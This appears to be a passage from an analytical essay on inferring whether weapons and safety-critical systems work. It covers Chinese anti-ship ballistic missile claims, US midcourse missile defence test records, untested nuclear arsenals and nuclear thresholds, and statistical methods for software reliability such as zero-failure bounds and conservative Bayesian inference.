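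There are reasons to doubt this first claim of a complete test. The War Zone's *Chinese Long-Range Ballistic Missiles Struck Moving Ship In South China Sea* noted that Wang apparently gave no details of the ship, its speed or how the missiles found it, and called the capability unconfirmed. Wang described the launch as a warning to the United States, so he had a motive to claim success. RSIS's *China’s Ballistic Missiles and Uncertainty At Sea* (2020), a commentary from Singapore, also linked the late announcement to propaganda. The accounts differ on the location too. Wang put the ship south of the Paracels, but an American defence official, in a newspaper article that Erickson reproduces, said the missiles came down between the Paracels and Hainan, which lies to the north-west.

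If Wang was right, one hit by one DF-21D would show capability, but at 95% confidence the missile's failure probability could still be as high as 0.95. Nothing in his account suggests that the target tried to defend itself. An analyst in late 2020 could have raised their estimate of the odds that the missile can hit a moving ship in favourable conditions, but would have had no basis for estimating its hit rate in war. Erickson wrote at the time that China had still not validated critical parts of its targeting network.

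The Pentagon's most recent published view, in its December 2025 report, is firmer about deployment. According to *Key Pentagon China Military Power Report Reveal* (Erickson, 2025), the report lists four types of Chinese missile with an anti-ship ballistic version. One is the DF-27, which has a range of 5,000 to 8,000 km, and Erickson describes its anti-ship version as operational. The report itself, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (Department of Defense, 2025), says that in 2024 Chinese forces practiced striking targets at sea and American forces in the Pacific. The Pentagon judges that enough such strikes could seriously disrupt the American presence there.

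Fifteen years of continued investment are better evidence than the first deployment. China's leaders have had time to see test results and could have dropped the idea, but they extended it to other missiles. But they still want deterrence and may be badly informed about their own weapons. The Pentagon report describes a Chinese campaign, announced in July 2024, against corruption in the armed forces and collusion with private firms. An analyst can say with fair confidence that China's leaders believe in these missiles, and that at least one type can probably hit a moving ship in a prepared test. The public evidence does not show how likely the missiles are to hit a carrier that is manoeuvring, jamming radar and firing back.

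### Ground-based Midcourse Defense

The American missile defence system is a useful comparison because outsiders know both how the government decided to deploy it and how it performed in later tests. CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System* gives 16 December 2002 as the date of the President's order to deploy it by 2004. Five days before the order, an intercept test had failed because the kill vehicle, the part that collides with the warhead, did not separate from its booster. The government had set a date but no technical requirements, so it would very probably have deployed the interceptors whether or not they were reliable. The likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1.

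An outsider in 2004 should have kept whatever estimate the tests supported. Prototypes had hit the target in five of eight attempts (63%) in easy conditions. The table continues the record using two Missile Defense Agency documents. *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021) lists the later tests, and *Flight Test Ground Based Midcourse Defense-12 (FTG-12)* (2023) announced a further hit.

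| Period | What flew | Tests | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1999 to December 2002 | Prototypes, before deployment | 8 | 5 |
| December 2004 to February 2005 | Prototypes, after deployment | 2 | 0 |
| September 2006 to July 2013 | Operational interceptors | 6 | 3 |
| June 2014 to December 2023 | Operational interceptors, mostly newer versions | 4 | 4 |

In both tests just after deployment, the interceptor failed to leave the ground. The first intercept test of the kind of kill vehicle deployed in the silos came in September 2006, almost two years after the system went on alert. The agency counts that test as a hit. The Pentagon's test office scored it "no kill" because the vehicle struck only a glancing blow (Lewis and Grego, 2021, *Ground-Based Intercept (GBI) Intercept Tests*). The agency therefore counts 12 hits in 20 tests, while the test office counts 11, or 55%.

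Since deployment, the system has hit in seven of 12 tests, or 58%. That is close to the prototypes' 63% and far from the official forecast of about 90%. If the true rate had been 90%, the chance of five or more failures in 12 tests would have been about 1 in 230. The prototype tests were a much better guide than either the forecast or the decision to deploy.

In October 2025 the Missile Defense Agency defended the system in an internal memo, claiming that the interceptors "have displayed a 100% accuracy rate in testing for more than a decade" (quoted in Senator Markey's 2025 letter to the defence secretary). The claim fits the last four tests, but any count that starts just after the latest failure will show a perfect record. With only four tests, all hits, the failure probability could still be as high as 0.53 at 95% confidence.

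Engineers changed the interceptors after the earlier failures, so it's reasonable to give the recent tests more weight when judging the newer versions. But in 2019, 20 of the 44 deployed interceptors still carried the oldest operational kill vehicle. The last test of that version in Lewis and Grego's table, which runs to 2021, was a failure in July 2013.

The tests have also been easier than an attack would be. Only two of the 19 tests up to 2021 were operational. In *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, its report for fiscal 2025, the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) says the system has demonstrated the capability to defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The office adds that the agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate a particular new feature rather than to be realistic, and that nobody can fully assess the effectiveness of the wider missile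 defence network without a simulation that the agency has stopped funding. The system's only engagement of a target that year was simulated.

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) is harsher, concluding that no missile defence has yet proved effective against realistic intercontinental threats, and that American capabilities are low and will probably stay low for 15 years. Grego co-chaired that study and works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of the programme, so her articles and the study are not independent opinions. But their count of hits and misses matches the agency's own list, except for the disputed 2006 test.

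### Assuming that an enemy's weapon works

Military planners may object that they have to assume an enemy's weapon works, and they are often right to act on that assumption. Suppose losing a carrier would cost 100 units, and a countermeasure costing 5 would certainly prevent the loss. The countermeasure is worth buying whenever the probability of a hit is above 5%. A planner who puts that probability at 10% and one who puts it at 90% should both buy it, so you can't tell from the purchase how likely either of them thinks a hit is.

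The US Navy acted in this way in 2013. While the Pentagon still doubted that China could target a carrier far out at sea, the heads of the Navy and the Air Force were publicly explaining how to defeat such weapons. Jamming a radar or disrupting surveillance could be enough, since the attacker needs every step to succeed.

Reporting the planning assumption as a finding causes trouble because other decisions need a higher probability. If keeping carriers out of the western Pacific would do 60 units of harm on the same scale, it makes sense only when the chance of losing one is above 60%. Critics of the carrier cited the DF-21D as a reason to cut the fleet sharply. Admiral John Richardson, then head of the Navy, replied in 2016 that it is "actually really hard to achieve a hit" and that the Navy could manage the danger. The War Zone's *Top Navy Intel Officer Hopes China Will Keep Dumping Money*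 (2021) reported that in January 2021 the Navy's intelligence chief hoped China would keep spending money on these missiles. Both men were defending a service built around carriers, so their confidence needs discounting too.

Prudence also leads the two sides to opposite assumptions about the same weapon. An American admiral should plan for the DF-21D to hit, while a Chinese general should plan for it to miss. Similarly, Washington should allow for the American interceptors failing, while Russia and China have reason to build more missiles in case they work. Each side's assumption may be sensible for planning, but neither is an estimate of the weapon's probability of working, which is the same for both sides in given conditions.

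An outsider who reads that a foreign weapon is "operational" should find out whether the official who said so was estimating its performance or telling commanders what to prepare for. In the second case, the official would probably say the same about a weapon that doesn't work, so the statement is little evidence that the weapon works (its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

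## Ask what the size of a stockpile reveals

The size of a weapon stockpile indicates the least its owner could have spent on it, and a long production run shows that the factories can make the same thing repeatedly. The size also limits what the owner can do, since a country with 40 missiles can't fire 50. But all of this would be equally true if the design didn't work. The US Army, for example, ordered 146 Sergeant York guns even though their radar was unreliable.

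A large stockpile can even be a sign that planners doubt the weapon. If failures are independent, a planner who expects a weapon to work nine times in ten needs two to be 99% sure of at least one success, while a planner who expects it to work half the time needs seven. The likelihood ratio for a large stockpile is therefore hard to guess and could be above or below 1.

When a programme is secret, the size of its stockpile is uncertain. In *Israel*, the historian Avner Cohen reports that estimates of how many nuclear warheads Israel has usually range from fewer than 100 to 200 or more. The Nautilus Institute's *Israel’s NC3 Profile* extends the range to 300.

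### Many copies of one design

Suppose a design has a 10% chance of a shared fault that disables every unit. Without that fault, each unit has a 95% chance of working, independently of the others. The expected number of working units out of 100 is 0.9 × 95 = 85.5. That average is misleading, because either about 95 units would work or none would.

With *f* for the chance of the shared fault, *r* for the reliability of a unit without it, and *n* for the number of units:

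chance that none works = *f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *r*)ⁿ

The second term shrinks quickly as *n* grows, but the first does not change. The last column of the table covers the case where the units are split equally between two designs with independent faults.

| Units | Expected to work | Chance that none works, one design | Chance that none works, two designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 10.2% | 2.1% |
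| 10 | 8.55 | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 85.5 | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 855 | 10.0% | 1.0% |

A common mistake is to take the average reliability of 85.5% and treat the units as independent. The chance that ten units all fail then appears to be about four in a billion, when it is really one in ten. The same mistake is possible with any identical products, including copies of one AI model.

An assessor would learn far more from one realistic test than from another 900 units in the stockpile. If the tested unit works, the design can't have a fault that disables every unit. If it fails, the probability of a shared fault rises from 10% to 69%, because a unit of a sound design seldom fails. But real faults often appear only in certain conditions, so a success rules out only the faults that would have shown up in that test.

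A second design reduces the chance of total failure from 10% to 1%, because both designs would have to be faulty (0.1 × 0.1). But it also reduces the chance that every unit is of a sound design from 90% to 81%. Two designs are therefore much safer for an owner who needs only a few working units, but one is better if at least 80 of 100 must work.

Fetter (1992), in *Reasons for Nuclear Testing*, suggested using different warhead designs as insurance under a test ban. The American Trident II missile was to carry two very different warheads, so if confidence in one fell, the Navy could rely more on the other. But a fault in the missile would disable both. Two designs can also fail together because they share parts, materials, suppliers or computer models, or because of a shared mistake, as when seven American warhead designs had the same ageing problem. If each design has a 10% chance of a fault,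 the chance that both fail is 1% if the faults are independent, but 5% if finding a fault in one would raise the chance of a fault in the other to 50%.

### When a state counts as nuclear-armed

Before counting a country's bombs, analysts have to decide whether it has any, and they disagree about how to tell. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1967. The alternative criterion is whether a state has a "significant quantity" of fissile material, roughly enough for one bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets this at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, according to *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Levite and Dalton, 2026).

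There are both strategic and technical arguments for the material criterion. In 1979 Albert Wohlstetter and two co-authors argued that a government within days or hours of being able to use a nuclear explosive in effect already has nuclear weapons. Fetter wrote that a state can design and build a first-generation device, and have high confidence in it, without a nuclear test. In his view, only the lack of suitable material was stopping many nations from assembling reliable weapons.

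In *When Does a State Become a “Nuclear Weapon State”?* (2010), the political scientist Jacques Hymans argued against the material criterion. He pointed out that outsiders can see a test but usually have to guess how much material a secretive state has, and that political pressure can influence their guesses. He thought that going from material to a working arsenal was much harder, technically and politically, than the criterion implies. He also worried that a lower bar would tempt more states to claim nuclear status.

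Hymans's main example was North Korea. In November 1993 American intelligence judged that there was a "better than even" chance that the country had one or two nuclear weapons. By 2002 the CIA was telling Congress without qualification that it had one and possibly two. Analysts had inferred these weapons only from an estimated amount of plutonium. In 2008 North Korea handed over about 18,000 pages of records, which reportedly showed that it had removed no plutonium from its reactor before 1992. North Korea had produced the records itself, but Hymans thought they would be very hard to fake. North Korea's first test, in October 2006, had a yield of between 0.2 and 1 kiloton, by far the lowest of any country's first test.

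Even if the American estimate of the plutonium had been right, the 2006 result would be a reason not to count material as bombs. But a test is also an imperfect sign that a state has weapons. India exploded a device in 1974, with a disappointing yield of perhaps 2 to 4 kilotons. According to Jo and Gartzke, who compiled data on nuclear programmes, it made no weapons until the late 1980s. After its 1998 tests, it still needed about a year of work to have a usable force. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, counts ten states that have acquired deliverable nuclear weapons, and notes where his dates differ from those of other scholars.

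Neither criterion measures reliability, because a state can have a significant quantity of material without having a bomb, and one successful explosion shows only that a device worked once. For reliability, it is more useful to ask what to conclude about a state that apparently has weapons but has never tested one.

### When a missing test is evidence

A missing test is evidence against a working weapon only if the state would have tested one. Let *t* be the chance that a state with a working weapon would have tested it successfully by now and that outsiders would have noticed. A state without a working weapon can't have tested one successfully, so the likelihood ratio of a missing test is 1 − *t*.

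An assessor might start with a 50% probability that the weapon works. If *t* is 0.9, the ratio is 0.1 and that probability falls to 9%. If *t* is 0.1, the ratio is 0.9 and it falls only to 47%.

In Israel's case *t* was close to zero. Cohen reports that Levi Eshkol, prime minister from 1963 to 1969, gave the nuclear project little political guidance but prohibited a full-yield test. He had promised that Israel would not bring nuclear weapons into the Middle East before another country did, and a test would have made that promise impossible to believe. In September 1969 his successor, Golda Meir, reached an understanding with President Nixon that the United States would tolerate an Israeli bomb as long as Israel neither tested nor acknowledged it. Israel would not have tested even if its bombs were excellent, so the lack of a test was almost no evidence that it had none.

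A lack of visible proof may have misled American officials. In January 1968 the State Department believed that Israel had "not embarked on a program to produce a nuclear weapon", according to *Israel crosses the threshold* (2006). But the Nautilus Institute says Israel assembled its first rudimentary devices on the eve of the June 1967 war.

Israel's political reasons for not testing its weapons are not evidence that they would work, because a design that nobody has exploded may contain a fault that only an explosion would reveal. Israel did have some substitutes for testing. *Iran and the Nuclear Threshold* (Hymans and Gratias, 2013) cites allegations that France let Israeli scientists watch its nuclear tests and use the data, and it describes the Israeli team as highly capable. This is a reason to lower the estimated chance that the weapons share a fault, but outsiders can't say by how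 much.

In 1977 the Soviet Union and the United States discovered that South Africa was preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert, and both pressed it to stop. Levite and Dalton note that South Africa had not yet produced any highly enriched uranium, so even preparations for a test did not mean that it had a bomb. It later built a handful of weapons in secret. An analyst in the 1980s who took the lack of an announced test as proof that South Africa was unarmed would have been wrong. Foreign pressure was one reason not to test in peacetime, and another, according to Hymans, was that South Africa was keeping a test in reserve as a warning to an enemy.

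South Africa may have tested a nuclear device before it built its small stockpile. Hymans and Gratias find considerable circumstantial evidence of a secret South African explosion in 1979. A test would be much harder to keep secret now because an international network of sensors, built to monitor the test ban, covers the world. Outsiders detected even North Korea's failed test in 2006.

In North Korea's case, the missing test pointed to the right conclusion. In 2005 James Kelly, who had recently left his post as the State Department's senior official for East Asia, said a test "would just tell us what we already know". The failed test the next year suggested that North Korea had waited so long simply because it had not been able to build a working bomb. This is easier to see in hindsight. An analyst in the 1990s could not have put *t* very high, because a government whose enemies already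 believe in its bomb has less reason to test it. If *t* was 0.5, the missing test should have halved the odds of a working weapon, which is far from ruling it out. Levite and Dalton now list North Korea among the states that succeeded in acquiring nuclear weapons.

### Predicting who would test

Hymans wanted analysts to estimate something like *t* by studying each state's reasons to test. He proposed keeping the test as the basic criterion and starting from the hypothesis that civilian-run programmes are very unlikely to field bombs without testing, while military-run programmes sometimes will. He reasoned that an untested arsenal is useful mainly for surprise, which armed forces tend to value more than civilians do. Armed forces also want weapons that work, so he still expected most to test. If a military-run programme had enough material for a bomb but had not tested one, he would call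 the state non-nuclear and add an asterisk to show doubt.

His evidence was the record of ten states. All the civilian-run programmes tested before fielding weapons. Three of the six military-run programmes did so too, or four if South Africa tested in 1979. Israel and Pakistan apparently did not.

In a published reply, *A Nuanced Approach to Nuclear Weapons Analysis*, Shire (2010) agreed with keeping the test criterion but objected that ten countries were too few to support the hypothesis. A calculation supports this objection. If civilian or military control made no difference, two exceptions distributed at random among the ten states would both fall in the military group one time in three.

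The coding of the cases is also fragile. In 2013 Hymans and Gratias decided that Pakistan probably had no operational weapons before its 1998 tests after all. They cited its former president, Pervez Musharraf, who said the weapons became operational about a year after the tests. That leaves Israel as the only exception, and a single exception would fall in the military group six times in ten by chance.

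Shire's other objections concerned Iran. She found the civilian-military distinction artificial there because the Revolutionary Guards were involved in all such sensitive work, even though a civilian agency ran the enrichment programme. Hymans had stressed the costs of Israel's secrecy, including embarrassment abroad and damage to its democracy, but Shire doubted that Israel's experience would discourage Iran. She thought Iran might see an untested bomb as a way to gain regional power while avoiding the isolation and war that a test would bring.

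Hymans and Gratias replied that Israel's course depended on conditions that Iran lacked. Israel had a domestic taboo on discussing the bomb and a state strong enough to enforce silence. Its main ally accepted the policy, it had no nuclear-armed rival in the region, and its scientists were good enough to manage without a test. Iran had rival factions that boasted about the nuclear programme, the United States as an enemy, nuclear-armed neighbours, and a record of poor engineering.

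They also looked at how Iran had behaved with other weapons, and counted 35 flight tests of its medium-range missiles and space rockets between 1998 and 2012, including several after the UN Security Council had banned such launches. Israel, by contrast, apparently did not test a ballistic missile from its own territory until 1987, nearly twenty years after it first deployed one. This was a good way to estimate *t* because it relied on what Iran had done rather than on guesses about its motives. But a nuclear test would have provoked a much stronger reaction than a missile launch, so a government that tests missiles freely might still hesitate to test a bomb. Iran has not acquired a bomb, so the forecast that it would test one before building an arsenal remains unproved.

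### Simple designs need less proof

How much an untested weapon should worry us depends on what kind of weapon it is. The physicist Richard Garwin (1997), in *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing*, considered what a state without nuclear weapons could build in secret under a test ban. The confidence it could have in the result falls as the design becomes more complex:

1. A gun-type uranium bomb, the simplest kind: reasonable confidence.
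2. A first-generation implosion bomb: somewhat less confidence, and more difficulty.
3. A more advanced implosion bomb that uses less material: increasing uncertainty.
4. A boosted bomb, which uses some fusion to improve performance: still greater uncertainty.
5. A two-stage thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb: very little confidence.

American decisions in 1945 fit this order. The United States tested its implosion design in New Mexico and about three weeks later dropped a gun-type bomb, a design it had never exploded, on Hiroshima. Later, with far more experience, it typically used about six nuclear tests to develop each new model. France reportedly used about 22.

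Garwin and Fetter disagree about how much confidence a state could have in untested first-generation implosion bombs. Fetter thought modern computers and non-nuclear experiments could give high confidence in a first device. Garwin accepted that a state could build an implosion weapon without a nuclear test, but thought "real organizations of real people" would have little confidence in a stockpile of such weapons. Pakistan's experience supports Garwin. Samar Mubarakmand, one of the country's leading physicists, recalled that his colleagues needed the 1998 tests to validate their design, even though Pakistan allegedly had extensive Chinese help.

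Garwin's ranking is an expert's judgement of how confident the builders could be, and confidence can differ from reliability. Fetter also distinguishes the two, and suggests that scientists may grow more confident when they have no experiments to prove them wrong. That is a reason to give less weight to his report that Sweden had high confidence in a bomb it designed in the 1950s and never tested.

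The ranking is still useful for systems of any kind. A simple design has fewer ways to go wrong, and if a design is close to one that has passed realistic tests, some of those results apply to it too. Both reduce *f*, the chance of a shared fault. Cutting *f* from 10% to 2% makes total failure five times less likely, which no increase in production could do. But an assessor should ask what has changed since the tested version, because even a small change can matter. The American W52 warhead, for example, failed its test after its designers replaced the explosive.

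A state with a simple bomb design has less need to test it, so *t* is lower and the lack of a test is weaker evidence that the state has no bomb. The lack of any test is a strong reason to doubt that a hydrogen bomb works, unless the state obtained a proven design or test data from someone else.

### Material, parts and know-how

In recent work on the "nuclear threshold", Levite and Dalton try to judge a state's nuclear status by more than whether it has tested a device or holds a significant quantity of fissile material. They define a threshold state as one that could acquire at least one nuclear explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to do so. They look for progress in five areas: fissile material, the ability to turn it into a warhead, delivery vehicles, military organisation, and a strategy for using the threshold position. A state can be well ahead in one area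 and behind in another.

Most assessments concentrate on material because outsiders can observe and measure it more easily than the rest of a programme. It is also the only area the IAEA has a mandate to monitor. Levite and Dalton warn that relying on it can be very misleading. Insiders make mistakes too. Iraqi nuclear scientists, for example, promised Saddam Hussein faster progress than was technically possible. Foreign experts, who usually come from established nuclear powers, may judge a programme by what their own countries did several decades ago.

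Having all the parts is better evidence than having the material, but it still isn't evidence of reliability. Levite and Dalton describe Pakistan in the early 1990s as a "screwdriver turn away" from a bomb, with its cores, warheads and delivery vehicles kept apart. Yet its scientists were still unsure of their design until 1998. An accurate count of Pakistan's components in 1995 would have shown how many bombs it could assemble, but would not have changed the chance that they all shared a fault.

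Analysts now combine different signs, as the case of Iran shows. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, a 2026 article on Iran's nuclear strategy, treats the capacity to build a bomb as a spectrum of technology and skills. By October 2023 Iran could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for its first bomb within weeks, but American intelligence judged that it was not doing the work needed to produce a testable device.

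From about March 2024, American and Israeli intelligence detected Iranian computer modelling, metallurgical research and work with explosives that could help build a weapon. American officials said this could "shrink the knowledge gap" but did not amount to a new weapons programme. By July the intelligence agencies had dropped their earlier statement that Iran was not doing the key work. Iran could already easily obtain the material for a bomb, and the agencies changed their assessment because of what Iranian scientists appeared to be learning.

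In late 2024 or early 2025 Iran reportedly began to explore a cruder device, presumably because it would be quicker to build. If so, Garwin's ranking suggests that the device would also have needed less testing, so the absence of a test would have been less reassuring. In June 2025 Israel struck nuclear sites and targeted scientists it linked to weapons work, and the United States then bombed the underground enrichment plants. The attacks set the programme back significantly but did not eliminate the stockpile of uranium enriched to 60%, which lay in tunnels too deep for American bombs. The size of the stockpile alone therefore would not have revealed most of the damage.

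## How much trouble-free use supports a reliability claim

Counting how often a system has been used can show whether it works, unlike counting the units in a stockpile. Each time the system does its job in real conditions, a high failure probability becomes less plausible. If the record contains no failures, a short calculation gives the strongest reliability claim that the record alone can support.

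### The zero-failure formula

Suppose a system has a probability *p* of failing on each use, and its uses are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* uses without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% confidence bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance exactly 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

When *n* is large, the 95% bound is very close to 3/*n*. After 100 uses without a failure, the failure probability could still be almost 3%, and after 1,000 uses it could be 0.3%. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*. A single failure in the record raises the 95% bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

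The formula also gives the number of successes needed to support a reliability claim. Showing that a system works at least 95% of the time takes 59 successes in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. Showing 99% takes 299 successes, and 99.9% takes 2,995. Those are a lot of tests for an expensive weapon. Even if all 20 intercept tests of the American missile defence system had been hits, its failure probability could have been as high as 14%.

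If a system runs continuously and fails at a rate *r*, the chance that it runs for *t* hours without a failure is e^(−*rt*). After *t* hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/*t*. Showing at that level that the rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or one failure in 100,000 hours, takes about 300,000 hours without a failure. That is 34 years on one machine, or about four months on 100 machines if their hours are equally informative.

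The 95% is not the probability that the system meets the claim, which also depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four "safety integrity levels" (SILs), from SIL 1 for the least demanding functions to SIL 4 for the most demanding. It sets separate limits for functions that act only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, and for those that run continuously. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the trouble-free record that each limit requires:

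| Level | Failures per demand, below | Demands without failure, 95% (99%) | Failures per hour, below | Hours without failure, 95% (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 30 (46) | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (460,000) |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 300 (460) | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million (4.6 million) |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻³ | 3,000 (4,600) | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (46 million) |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 (46,000) | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million (460 million) |

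These are the minimum figures for each level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the standard's own table, which generally requires ten times as much trouble-free use. Each level covers a tenfold range of failure rates, and the table uses the strict end of that range.

Some real reliability requirements are modest enough to demonstrate by testing. The software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. According to Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. By the formula, that takes between 3,000 and 4,600 realistic simulated demands. The target could be this modest because the station had other protection, including a hard-wired backup.

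### Claims that no record can support in time

In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, both at City University London, published *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a much-cited paper on how little a clean record proves. Suppose an assessor knows almost nothing about a system beforehand and treats all failure rates as equally plausible. After *t* hours without a failure, the assessor can average the chance of surviving another *s* hours over all the possible rates, weighting each rate by the chance that it would have produced the clean record. The result is simple:

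chance of no failure in the next *s* hours = *t* / (*t* + *s*)

If *s* equals *t*, the chance is one half, so a system that has run for a year without trouble has only about an even chance of doing so for another year. For a 99% chance of a trouble-free year, the assessor would need a record of 99 years without trouble. Other ways of expressing ignorance give somewhat different figures, but the record still has to grow in proportion to the period the claim covers.

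Trouble-free use can't provide enough evidence for the most demanding requirements before a system is deployed. By the zero-failure formula, showing that software meets the aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take three billion hours without such a failure. About 27,000 commercial jets were in service in 2021. If they all ran the same software and each flew 3,000 hours a year, they would need 37 years to reach that total.

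A system may still be far more reliable than anyone can show. Littlewood and Strigini call the record of some critical aircraft systems extraordinarily impressive, and accept that these systems may have reached the required reliability. But that evidence came from decades of flying after the decision to deploy them.

In a review of the debate, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that the limit on the reliability testing can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford. They reject the common belief that they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Cheap computers have raised the limit by letting engineers simulate far more demands than in 1993. The main doubts are then whether the simulated demands are realistic and whether the test equipment would detect a failure. Where testing still can't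 show that a system meets its requirement, they suggest setting a less stringent one, at least at first, and treating the choice as a political one about acceptable risk.

A very simple backup can allow a modest record to support a stronger reliability claim. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter on evaluating safety software, gives an example in which testing has shown that the complex main system fails on about 1 in 1,000 demands. The backup is so simple that it may contain no faults, and the assessor puts the chance that it contains any at 1 in 1,000. The probability that both fail on the same demand is then at most one in a million.

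The assessor must also allow for a shared cause that disables both systems, such as a misunderstood requirement. The British nuclear industry does not accept claims below 1 in 100,000 for the probability of such a failure, so the total probability that both fail comes to 1.1 in 100,000. The shared cause accounts for more than 90% of that total, and further testing of the main system would not reduce that part.

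### Starting from a partial belief

An assessor who already has good evidence about a system can rely on a shorter record of trouble-free use. That evidence might come from how engineers built the software or from the history of similar products. Turning it into a prior is difficult, because a complete prior gives a probability to every range of possible failure probabilities, and few people could justify so much detail.

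Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, asks the assessor for much less. It works in four steps:

1. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, for example "I am 75% sure that the failure probability is no more than 1 in 100,000."
2. Many different priors fit this statement, and the method considers all of them.
3. For each prior, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the reliability claim is true, given the observed record.
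4. The assessor reports the lowest of these probabilities.

The 75% figure comes from an example in Salako and Zhao's *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). In the example, a system passes *n* tests without a failure, and the claim is that it fails on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands.

The worst prior puts each part of the belief where a pessimist would. The 75% must lie at or below 1 in 100,000. A pessimist puts all of it at exactly 1 in 100,000, because a better system would be more likely to pass the tests, so passing them would support it more.

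The other 25% could lie anywhere above 1 in 100,000. A pessimist would not put it near 1, because such a bad system would fail almost at once and the clean record would rule it out. The hardest bad system to rule out is one that only just misses the claim, so the pessimist puts the whole 25% just above 1 in 10,000. Bayes' rule then gives:

lowest probability that the claim is true = 0.75 × (1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ / [0.75 × (1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ + 0.25 × (1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ]

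With no tests, this is 75%. It rises to 88% after 10,000 clean tests and reaches 95% after about 20,500. The zero-failure formula, which uses no prior belief, requires 30,000.

The saving depends entirely on the starting belief. An assessor who started out 50% sure would need about 32,700 clean tests, and one who started out 10% sure would need about 57,000. The method prevents the assessor from adding unsupported detail to the prior, but it can't correct a starting belief of 75% that is itself unsupported.

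### When more successes lower confidence

These calculations assume that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao also consider an assessor who has some doubt about that. Their model has a second unknown, the probability that a failure is immediately followed by another. In the extreme case, every run has the same outcome as the first, so the system either always works or always fails.

A system of this kind with slightly more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in the failing state narrowly misses the claim, yet it has a 99.99% chance of passing a million tests. A good system with independent runs and a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 would fail ten times on average in a million tests, and almost certainly at least once. A million successes in a row would therefore be evidence that the system is the bad one.

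The table repeats the earlier example and adds a column for an assessor who thinks there is a 1% chance that runs are correlated. The 1% is invented, and the calculation again uses the worst prior that fits it.

| Tests without a failure | Lowest probability that the claim is true, runs certainly independent | The same, with a 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 87% |
| 30,000 | 98% | 96% |
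| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| 100,000 | above 99.9% | 96% |
| 300,000 | above 99.9% | 79% |
| 1,000,000 | above 99.9% | 0.3% |

With the doubt included, confidence never rises much above 97.5%, and it begins to fall after about 55,000 tests. Salako and Zhao suggest that a poor system might keep passing because the tests are easier than real use, or because the equipment that checks the results is missing failures.

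Salako and Zhao (2022) conclude in a companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, that assuming independence can make assessments "extremely optimistic". In the example above, the doubt subtracts only about two percentage points at 30,000 tests, where most test programmes would stop anyway. But extra tests eventually stop helping, so someone with 50,000 clean results would do better to check the tests than to run another 50,000.

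Confidence does not fall in this way if the assessor thinks the system might have no faults. A fault-free system would also pass a million tests, so a long clean record no longer favours the conclusion that the system is unreliable. If the assessor is 70% sure that the system has no faults and again has a 1% doubt about independence, confidence keeps rising towards about 98.6%. This starting assumption is reasonable for a simple reactor shutdown device, but Salako and Zhao do not think it is reasonable for driverless cars, which rely on imperfect machine learning.

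### After a failure

Real records often include a failure. In 1997 Littlewood and David Wright showed that, after the fault is fixed, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the repair made no difference than to start counting again from zero. Repairs can miss the cause or introduce new faults.

In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) extend the worst-prior method to records like this. They ask how many demands a system must face before an assessor can be 99% sure that it will handle the next 46. An assessor who treats all failure probabilities as equally plausible needs 4,602 demands without a failure. With one failure, the total rises to 9,229.

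Suppose the assessor keeps only a rough outline of the same belief: how much probability lies below one in a million, between that and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. Under the worst prior that fits this outline, the assessor needs 46,861 demands if there are no failures and 52,320 if there is one. Many priors fit the outline, and guarding against the worst of them makes the required failure-free run about ten times longer than under the full belief.

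Salako and Muhammad also find that with some starting beliefs, one failure makes the claim impossible to support. An assessor might have good reason to think the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000 but no reason to think it is much lower. After a failure, the worst prior can put the system at 1 in 1,000, which gives it only about a 95% chance of handling the next 46 demands. More successes can't raise that chance to 99%, because the assessor has no evidence that separates systems at 1 in 1,000 from better ones. The assessor would need another kind of evidence, such as an analysis of the design.

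### The dispute over "proven in use"

Under IEC 61508, a company may argue that existing software is "proven in use", and the standard's guidance on service records relies on the zero-failure formula. Engineers have argued for years about whether this makes sense for software.

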